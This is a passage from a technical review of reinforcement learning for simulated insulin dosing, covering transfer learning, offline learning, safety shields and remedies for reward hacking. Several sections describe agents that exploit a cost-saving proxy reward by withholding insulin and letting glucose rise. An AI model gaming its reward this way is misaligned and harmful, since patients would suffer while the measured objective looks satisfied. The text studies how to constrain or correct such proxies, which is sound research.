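Fox and colleagues picked their source patients arbitrarily. In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Basu, Kondrup and colleagues tested whether it helps to pick a source patient who responds to insulin similarly to the new patient. They transferred a neural network that predicts the patient's next glucose reading, but trained the dosing policy from scratch. The agent learned from the new patient's own data and from 45-minute sequences generated by the network.

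To group the patients, they set glucose to 100 mg/dL with no food or insulin active, gave one very small dose, and timed the rise to 120 mg/dL. The index is

κ = (120 − 100) / (dose × minutes taken)

With the adult dose of 0.23 units, a patient who takes 60 minutes has a κ of 1.4 and one who takes 90 minutes has a κ of 1.0. A lower κ means the insulin held glucose down for longer. Nearly all the children fell into one group, the adolescents split into two, and four of the adults (003, 004, 006 and 007) formed their own group.

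These groups don't match the patients' daily insulin needs. The four adults need between 34 and 61 units a day, and the children's needs vary even more in relative terms. One likely reason is that the patients get no background insulin during the test, so the speed of the rise also depends on how much glucose the liver makes. The test would be awkward to repeat on a real patient, who would have to go without insulin for hours before it began.

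Matching the source patient to the new one seemed to help. Adult 006 learned faster with a network from adult 003, who is in the same group. Adult 008, who is in a different group, gained little from adult 003's network but did better with one from adult 002, a closer match. Basu and colleagues report similar trends in children and adolescents. Fine-tuning the network on the new patient's data consistently worked better than using it unchanged. Copying the source patient's dosing policy worked well at first, but policies trained on the new patient later did better. These comparisons use three training seeds and few target patients, so they support matching in general more than this particular index.

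Basu and colleagues also compared their method with standard controllers on one patient from each age group. A run ended as soon as glucose left the 70–200 mg/dL range, and the target zone was 100–150 mg/dL. The table shows times in hours, converted from their nine-minute steps, and the share of time in the zone, calculated from their averages.

| Patient | Average run: PID | Average run: matched agent | Share in target zone: PID | Share in target zone: matched agent |
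|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult 006 | 3.5 hours | 6.8 hours | 50% | 52% |
| Adolescent 010 | 3.0 hours | 5.8 hours | 44% | 46% |
| Child 010 | 2.5 hours | 6.8 hours | 45% | 51% |

The agent at least roughly doubled the time before glucose left the wider range, but spent only a slightly larger share of that time in the target zone. Its average run still lasted less than seven hours, much shorter than the ten-day tests in other studies.

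The abstract also reports 91% accuracy on real data, counting a prediction as accurate if it fell in the same glucose zone as the actual reading. The data came from one patient, and the predictions were for five minutes ahead. Glucose changes so little in five minutes that repeating the last reading might score about as well.

### Learning from stored records

Another way to avoid trial and error on the patient is to learn from records of an existing controller. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) tested this on all 30 virtual patients. Emerson, Guy and McConville recorded 208 days of treatment per patient under a tuned PID controller, with random variation added to the doses, and trained a separate agent on each patient's records. The agent controlled only basal insulin, and a formula set the meal boluses from carbohydrate estimates with a 10% error.

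An agent that learns only from records can badly overrate doses that the records don't contain, because nothing corrects its estimates. The study compared three algorithms that guard against this. BCQ considers only doses similar to the recorded ones, CQL lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar doses, and TD3-BC adds a training term that rewards copying the recorded dose. All three used Magni risk as the reward, and Emerson and colleagues print its formula correctly.

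TD3-BC had the lowest risk. It raised time in range from 61.6% under PID to 65.3%, or about 53 minutes a day, while time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.4% to 0.2%. The gain was uneven across age groups:

| Group | Time in range: PID | Time in range: TD3-BC | Time below 70: PID | Time below 70: TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65.8% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adolescents | 60.6% | 62.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
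| Children | 54.2% | 60.1% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Children gained the most time in range, and adolescents gained only 20 minutes a day. BCQ had slightly more time in range than TD3-BC overall, at 65.8%, but it raised adolescents' time below 70 mg/dL from 0.1% to 1.6%. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that part of TD3-BC's advantage over PID may come from the agents receiving an estimate of the carbohydrate still being absorbed, which the PID controller doesn't receive.

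They also trained a version of Fox and colleagues' agent, which did far worse, with 34.9% time in range and failures in 13.3% of runs. But they tested the network from the end of training, and Fox and colleagues had already found that this choice ruins the method's performance. The comparison with PID is therefore more informative.

Several further tests concerned conditions that a real patient would bring:

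- **Overestimated meals.** Patients overestimated their carbohydrate by an average of 20% or 40%, so their boluses were too large. TD3-BC had more time in range and less time below 70 than PID at both levels. With the 40% error, its time below 70 was 0.6 percentage points lower than PID's.
- **Irregular meals.** The standard deviation of meal times rose from zero to 30 and then 60 minutes. The abstract lists irregular meals among the problems that offline learning can correct for.
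- **Less data.** TD3-BC needed about 100 days of records to beat PID on time in range without adding lows. With about 21 days, its time in range was poor.
- **A worse teacher.** When the records came from the 20th-best PID settings, the agent kept glucose in range 3.9 points more than that controller did, but 13.2 points less than an agent trained on the best settings.

A basal-only agent can correct a bolus only to a limited extent. If a patient overestimates a 60-gram meal by 40%, the surplus insulin equals almost four hours of basal delivery, at the 30% basal share used above. Stopping the pump offsets this surplus slowly, and much of it will have acted before the offset is complete.

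### Safety limits learned on one patient

Most of the agents above trained on the patient they treated or on that patient's records. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes agents trained on one patient and tests them on others without further training. Its simulator adapts the simglucose patients and adds exercise, a daily rhythm and type 2 diabetes. For type 1 patients, it doubles the speed of carbohydrate absorption and lowers insulin sensitivity by a fifth to make control harder.

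The agent recommends boluses and meals, while basal insulin stays fixed. It receives the time of day and the timing and size of the next scheduled meal. The simulator also blocks boluses when glucose is below 70 mg/dL and lets the patient eat to treat low glucose. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those of Fox and colleagues' agents, which had no such help.

The study trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which maximize reward while keeping a separate safety cost under a limit:

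maximize E[Σ γ^t·R_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t·C_t] ≤ d

R_t is the reward, C_t the safety cost and d the limit. The averages E cover only training. If an agent trains on one patient, satisfying the limit for that patient doesn't guarantee that it will satisfy the limit for others.

For each age group and type of diabetes, the researchers trained on patient 01 and tested on patients 02 to 10. Training episodes lasted one day, and tests lasted seven days. The table compares the training and test results using Kovatchev's risk.

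| Algorithm | How it enforces the limit | Time in range: training patient | Time in range: new patients | Risk: training patient | Risk: new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | Adjustable penalty on cost | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lag | Adjustable penalty on cost | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| RCPO | Penalty built into the reward | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CPO | Constrained update | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
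| FOCOPS | Constrained update | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CUP | Update, then projection back within the limit | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| PCPO | Update, then projection back within the limit | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |

The paper gives time in range above 80% and risk below 5 as an example of a safe result. Seven algorithms met both conditions on the training patient and missed both on new patients. All seven lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range, so the method of enforcing the limit made little difference. Another algorithm, PCPO, never learned to control glucose.

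Some of that loss may occur because patient 01 is easier to treat than the other nine. If so, even agents trained on those nine patients would score lower on them. Training a separate agent on each of the nine and comparing its score with the transferred agent's would show how much of the loss comes from the change of patient.

The proposed remedy is a shield, a program that checks the agent's recommendations before the patient receives them. It pairs each of the agent's most likely boluses with every possible meal size and forecasts glucose for two hours. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes that option much less likely. If glucose is already below 60, it pushes the agent to recommend carbohydrate and no insulin. The agent needs no retraining, but the forecaster uses some of the new patient's records to adapt its predictions.

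A simpler shield with fixed rules served as a comparison. It forces carbohydrate below 70 mg/dL, blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a correction above 250 unless enough insulin is already active. These are the results for type 1 patients with two of the algorithms:

| Algorithm and shield | Time in range | Risk | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
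| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 4.8 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 6.0 | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, forecasts | 86.9% | 3.2 | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 78.7% | 5.5 | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 9.4 | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag, forecasts | 85.8% | 3.9 | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules prevented more lows than the forecasting shield did, but caused so many highs that overall risk rose. The forecasting shield reduced lows with little or no increase in highs.

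The abstract's gains of 13 to 14 points in time in range are for type 2 diabetes. For type 1, the paper reports an average gain of 6.08 points. This roughly matches its results only if CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that the shield did not help, are left out. The average across all eight algorithms is 4.5 points.

The paper also proves that real glucose stays above 70 mg/dL if the forecast stays above 80 and overestimates glucose by no more than 10. But the forecasts' average error in unseen type 1 data was 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. A margin of 10 mg/dL is too small for errors of that size, especially in children, who also react most strongly to a misjudged dose.

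### What an average can hide

Suppose two policies each treat ten patients. Under policy A, every patient has an average Magni risk of 7. Under policy B, nine patients have an average risk of 5. The tenth spends eight hours a day at 50 mg/dL and the rest at 140 mg/dL, which gives an average risk of 18.8.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Median risk | 7.0 | 5.0 |
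| Highest patient risk | 7.0 | 18.8 |

Policy B scores better on both the mean and the median, but it could kill the tenth patient. Training one agent on the average reward across patients will push the agent towards Policy B.

An average across virtual patients can hide one patient's poor result, as Fox and colleagues' results show. If adolescent 002 spends 97% of the time above 180 mg/dL and the other 29 patients spend 26%, the average is 28%, which looks unremarkable. Catastrophic failures can also be concentrated in one patient. Adult 009 accounted for most of them among the seven difficult patients whose agents trained on a fixed random sequence. If all of those failures were adult 009's, the average rate of 2.05% across the seven would mean a rate of about 14% for that patient.

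A study that tests several virtual patients should therefore report three things besides the average:

- **The worst patient.** Name the patient with the highest risk and the one with the most time below 70 mg/dL, and give their time in range, time below 70, time above 180 and failure rate. State how many patients exceed the 4% limit for time below 70.
- **The spread between patients.** Average each patient's runs first, then give the lowest, middle and highest results. An interquartile range is not enough, because with 30 patients it can leave out the worst seven.
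- **Each age group.** Give the same measures separately for children, adolescents and adults.

Studies should report variation between random seeds separately from variation between patients. Emerson and colleagues' margin of ±0.5 percentage points on time in range is a standard error between test seeds, while their averages for adults and children differ by ten points.

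## Constraining the policy or correcting the proxy

Researchers have tried two remedies for agents that save money on insulin but let glucose leave the target range. One keeps the faulty reward but penalizes the agent for straying from a trusted reference policy. The other corrects the reward, using judgements about which treatment records are better. In insulin dosing, how well the first remedy works depends heavily on what the penalty compares.

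### Small shortfalls in insulin

The simplest way to keep an agent near a reference policy is to penalize differences between their doses. In each situation the agent reaches, the experimenter compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to each possible dose (their action distributions). The penalty grows with the difference.

This works poorly for insulin because doses act slowly and their effects add up. Suppose a patient needs 40 units a day, or 0.139 units per five-minute step, and the agent gives 5% less. The difference at each step is 0.007 units, but each dose works for three to five hours, so glucose at any moment reflects the shortfall in the last 36 to 60 doses. Over a day the patient gets 2 units too few. If one unit lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL, the patient ends the day about 90 mg/dL higher, assuming nothing offsets the shortfall.

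The table measures both changes with the chi-squared divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows quickly as they move apart. The calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions with standard deviations of 0.05 units for doses and 50 mg/dL for glucose.

| | Reference policy | 5% less insulin | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average dose per step | 0.139 units | 0.132 units | 0.02 |
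| Average glucose | 150 mg/dL | 240 mg/dL | 24.5 |

This policy would incur a very small penalty if the penalty were based on doses, but a severe one if it were based on glucose levels. The two policies that Laidlaw and colleagues plot follow the same pattern, with similar doses but very different glucose levels.

A feedback controller should partly correct such a drift because it gives more insulin as glucose rises, and an agent that stayed close to it would do the same. But the reference policy here only imitates a PID controller, and it may respond badly at glucose levels that were rare in its training data.

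### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which cover the situations each policy reaches as well as its doses. Their agent maximizes

J(π, R_proxy) − λ·√χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base), with λ = σ_proxy·√(1 − r²)

where J is the average proxy reward, σ_proxy is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and r is its correlation with the true reward. A more reliable proxy therefore needs a smaller penalty. The divergence is

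χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base) = Σ μ_π(s, a)²/μ_base(s, a) − 1

so a combination of situation and dose becomes expensive if the agent produces it often and the reference policy rarely does.

An agent rewarded for saving insulin could improve a patient's health under this objective. The invented controller from the earlier cost proxy example keeps glucose at 110, 180 and 250 mg/dL for equal amounts of time and gives 0.133 units per step on average, with more at higher glucose. An agent could use less insulin by controlling glucose better, with half the time at 110 and a quarter at each of the other levels. It could also give no insulin and leave glucose very high, but the controller gives no insulin at very high glucose in only, say, one step out of a thousand. The table gives the results in units of insulin per step.

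| Strategy | Insulin saved | Penalty | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time at 110 mg/dL | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| No insulin, very high glucose | 0.133 | 0.71 | −0.58 |

Giving no insulin gets the highest reward by a wide margin when there is no penalty. The penalty makes it more rewarding for the agent to keep glucose at the level where the controller needs the least insulin.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

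(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r)·[(gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

In the example, the bound guarantees that the first strategy lowers average Kovatchev risk by at least 2.1 points, and the actual reduction is 2.5 points. The bound applies only if the agent avoids combinations that the reference policy never produces. In some tasks, no policy can make the bound positive. The objective then does not guarantee improvement, though it still discourages hacking.

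The real task has too many possible situations to count, because each observation contains 96 continuous values, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's steps from the reference policy's. Its output estimates how much more often the agent takes a given step than the reference policy does, and the training program subtracts a corresponding penalty from the reward. For one glucose policy, they found that these estimates were close to the exact values.

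### Glucose results with a constraint

The table gives the median total true reward over five training runs for each kind of penalty. It includes a second divergence, Kullback–Leibler (KL), which penalizes rare combinations less steeply. The last column divides the totals by 5,760 steps, the run length that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give for this environment.

| What the penalty compares | Divergence | True reward (thousands) | Standard deviation | Average risk |
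|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | Chi-squared | −74.8 | 11.8 | 13.0 |
| Doses | KL | −73.4 | 8.3 | 12.7 |
| Situations | Chi-squared | −54.7 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Situations | KL | −58.4 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| Situations and doses | Chi-squared | −47.6 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| Situations and doses | KL | −48.9 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

A penalty that compared only doses prevented the collapse to −599.0 that occurred without a penalty, but it didn't improve on the reference policy's −72.6. A chi-squared penalty that compared situations and doses together achieved 86% of the improvement that training on health risk did.

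For glucose, the choice of what to compare mattered much more than the choice of divergence. Comparing the dose as well as the situation raised the chi-squared score by 7,100, while switching from KL to chi-squared raised the best score by only 1,300. The dose probably matters because the proxy penalizes it. Laidlaw and colleagues' proof for comparing situations alone requires rewards that don't depend on the action, which here is the dose.

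These are best-case results. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with many values of λ, covering a hundredfold range for chi-squared, and reported the value with the highest true reward for each method. This is a fair way to compare the penalties, since λ was chosen the same way for each. But a designer who has only the proxy can't choose λ this way, and one who can calculate health risk could train on it instead. Across their environments, chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of λ than dose penalties did, so a poor guess does less harm.

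### Correcting the reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the agent free to move away from the reference policy and correct the reward instead. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts with the cost proxy and repeats these steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Collect treatment records from the agent and from a reference policy.
3. Ask a judge which record is better in each pair.
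4. Fit a correction to all the judgements so far and add it to the original proxy.

The correction is a neural network, g, which assigns a number to each step based on the situation before it, the dose and the situation after it:

corrected reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

Suppose the agent withholds insulin while the reference policy gives 40 units a day. At $0.32 a unit, the agent's proxy reward is about 4.4 cents a step higher than the reference policy's. The judge prefers the reference policy's record, so the correction must close that gap. It could raise the reward for the reference policy's steps or lower it for the agent's.

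Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the second option more likely. Their training loss penalizes corrections to the preferred record when the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, and to both records when it ranked them correctly. Without these penalties, the correction might teach the next agent to copy the reference policy, including its mistakes. Removing them made performance lower and less stable in every environment. The penalties shrink as the judge agrees with the proxy on more pairs, so the correction can still raise rewards that were too low. This matters here because the cost proxy also undervalues good treatment.

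The reference policy was a deliberately weak network that imitated a PID controller from only a handful of runs. Each round took 39 records from each policy and compared every pair across the two, giving 1,521 preferences. After two rounds, or 3,042 preferences, the repaired reward produced substantially better glucose control than every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch and constraining the agent to the same weak reference policy. No alternative overtook it after the first round, and the agent also did better than its reference policy.

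These results are averages over three training runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their method was more stable than the alternatives in their other three environments, but they don't claim this for glucose. They also found that the method matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a random network. That is encouraging, but matching other methods that start from a random policy doesn't establish good glucose control.

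### The simulated judge

No person compared any of these records. A program preferred record 1 to record 2 with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the records' total true rewards, discounted by 0.99 per step. If the program used the risk scores without rescaling them, it almost never made a mistake. A difference of 0.05 in average risk changes the discounted total by about 5, which makes the program choose the safer record 99.3% of the time. A clinician could hardly see the difference between an average risk of 7.00 and one of 7.05.

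The discounting also affects how well the judgements capture slow changes. To save memory, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues split each 20-day run into three parts of 160 hours. Half of a judgement's weight falls on the first six hours of a part, and 99% on the first 38. An agent that withholds all insulin would do badly in that time, but one that lets glucose rise slowly over several days could look acceptable at first. Splitting the runs helps if the discounting restarts with each part, because the second and third parts then begin after glucose has risen.

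Deaths could also distort the judgements, because every reward after a virtual patient dies is zero. Unless the true reward includes a large penalty for death, the program could rank a fatal overdose above survival at 400 mg/dL, and an agent in training could learn the same preference.

Real judges would make different mistakes, and 3,042 comparisons would take them about 51 hours at one minute each. If a judge instead scored each record once and a program derived the comparisons from those scores, two rounds of 78 records would need 156 scores. This would work only if the judge applied the same standard throughout.

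### Further training on the repaired reward

After checking that the original proxy still led to hacking, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saved time by training each agent for 1.5 million steps, or about 14 simulated years, instead of the 50 million steps that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues continued training on the repaired glucose reward, performance eventually got worse. In the traffic and epidemic environments, longer training left performance unchanged or improved it.

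The repaired reward is still a proxy, and longer training gives an agent more opportunity to find its remaining errors. The glucose simulator may be more vulnerable because its runs last 5,760 steps, compared with 300 for traffic and 192 for the epidemic. Small errors in the correction have more time to build up, and the judgements give little weight to most of each record. Collecting more comparisons after the longer training might fix the new errors, but each round requires training another agent and collecting another batch of judgements.

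### Drawing a reward on past records

In PAINT, a method Emerson and colleagues developed, patients mark up their own records instead of comparing pairs of them. The patient draws a line under a glucose trace, and its height ranges from −1 where treatment works against their goal to +1 where it serves the goal well. A neural network learns to predict the line and then scores the rest of the patient's data. Emerson and colleagues argue that comparing whole records makes it hard to tell which doses the patient liked, since each dose affects glucose for hours.

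PAINT also includes a constraint. It first trains a safe policy on Magni risk from stored data, then trains the patient's policy to maximize

λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − π_safe(s))²

where Q is the predicted future reward and the last term penalizes doses that differ from the safe policy's. The patient adjusts λ with a slider, and a higher value gives their preferences more influence.

Emerson and colleagues tested PAINT on three virtual patients, one from each age group. They used about six months of data per patient and, as with reward repair, used programs to annotate about three weeks of it. In one test, the simulated patients had different targets for average glucose, and PAINT came within 5 mg/dL of the average that a PID controller achieved with the same target. The table compares the total Magni risk for PAINT and the PID controller.

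| Glucose target | PID | PAINT | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg/dL | 34,490 | 33,420 | −3% |
| 120 mg/dL | 28,430 | 22,800 | −20% |
| 140 mg/dL | 23,320 | 17,560 | −25% |
| 160 mg/dL | 18,100 | 18,750 | +4% |
| 180 mg/dL | 25,220 | 22,854 | −9% |
| 200 mg/dL | 35,940 | 34,190 | −5% |
| None | 20,730 | 20,680 | 0% |

The average reduction in this test is about 9%, and the abstract reports 15% for common glucose goals. Marking good doses before meals in the annotations raised time in range after meals by 10%. Marking good responses to device errors reduced glucose variation afterwards by 1.6%. PAINT remained competitive with as little as two days of annotated data, which a patient could plausibly provide.

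PAINT's constraint compares doses, the approach that failed to improve glucose control in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment. Emerson and colleagues say the constraint prevents misguided feedback from making the policy dangerous. But when the simulated patients preferred 200 mg/dL instead of 140, PAINT adjusted their dosing to match, and their risk nearly doubled. This is correct behaviour if the patient wants the higher level, but it shows that the constraint allows large changes in glucose at the slider settings used. A patient whose annotations consistently favoured slightly too little insulin might get the same result without intending it.

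### Judging imagined treatment

Reward repair needs records of bad treatment, which nobody can collect from real patients. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) avoids this problem by using judgements about imagined records. Its method, EARS, uses two large language models, one acting as the person with a goal and the other as a facilitator. Together they produce a short list of measurable features and a likely range for each. EARS then creates imagined records by drawing random values from those ranges, picks the pairs whose ranking is most uncertain, and learns a weight for each feature from judgements of those pairs.

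For insulin, a judge might choose between two weeks described by features invented here for illustration: one with five hours below 70 mg/dL and 20 hours above 180, and another with one hour below and 40 above. A weekly total gives the last day as much weight as the first, so it can capture a slow rise in glucose that a heavily discounted judgement would miss. Some imagined weeks will be physically impossible, and the reward can only reflect harms that the features measure.

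Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on insulin dosing, epidemic policy and highway driving. They report that its rewards agreed with the true reward better than rewards a language model wrote directly, even when that model had a very detailed description of the goal. This held whether the judgements came from the true reward or from a language model.

They measured agreement by ranking 500 simulated runs with both rewards and checking how often the two rankings matched. The runs came from agents at different stages of training on the true reward, so they include poor early policies but not the policies an agent would find by exploiting the learned reward.

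### A good reference policy or reliable judgements

The reference policy must already treat patients reasonably well, because the constraint keeps the agent near it. Laidlaw and colleagues' best constrained agents had an average risk of about 8.3, only slightly better than the median of 8.86 for Fox and colleagues' individually tuned PID controllers. The two studies may not have used the same patients, but the comparison suggests that carefully tuning the PID controller could achieve much of the same gain. Constraining an agent to stay near the tuned controller might improve on both.

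Correcting the reward works with a much weaker reference policy, but needs accurate and consistent judgements. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried constraining the agent while learning a correction. With their weak reference policy, this needed more preferences than correcting the reward alone to reach the same glucose control, even though they used the true reward to choose the type and strength of the constraint. Combining the two remedies might work better with a good controller as the reference, but they didn't test this.

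Good reference policies for insulin dosing are easier to find than good clinical judgements of glucose records, since several closed-loop systems already have clinical approval. To correct a reward, clinicians would have to judge new records after each round of training, including records of treatment that no patient should receive. Clinicians can judge records in useful numbers, and they ranked 225 for the Glycemia Risk Index, but those records came from people receiving ordinary treatment.
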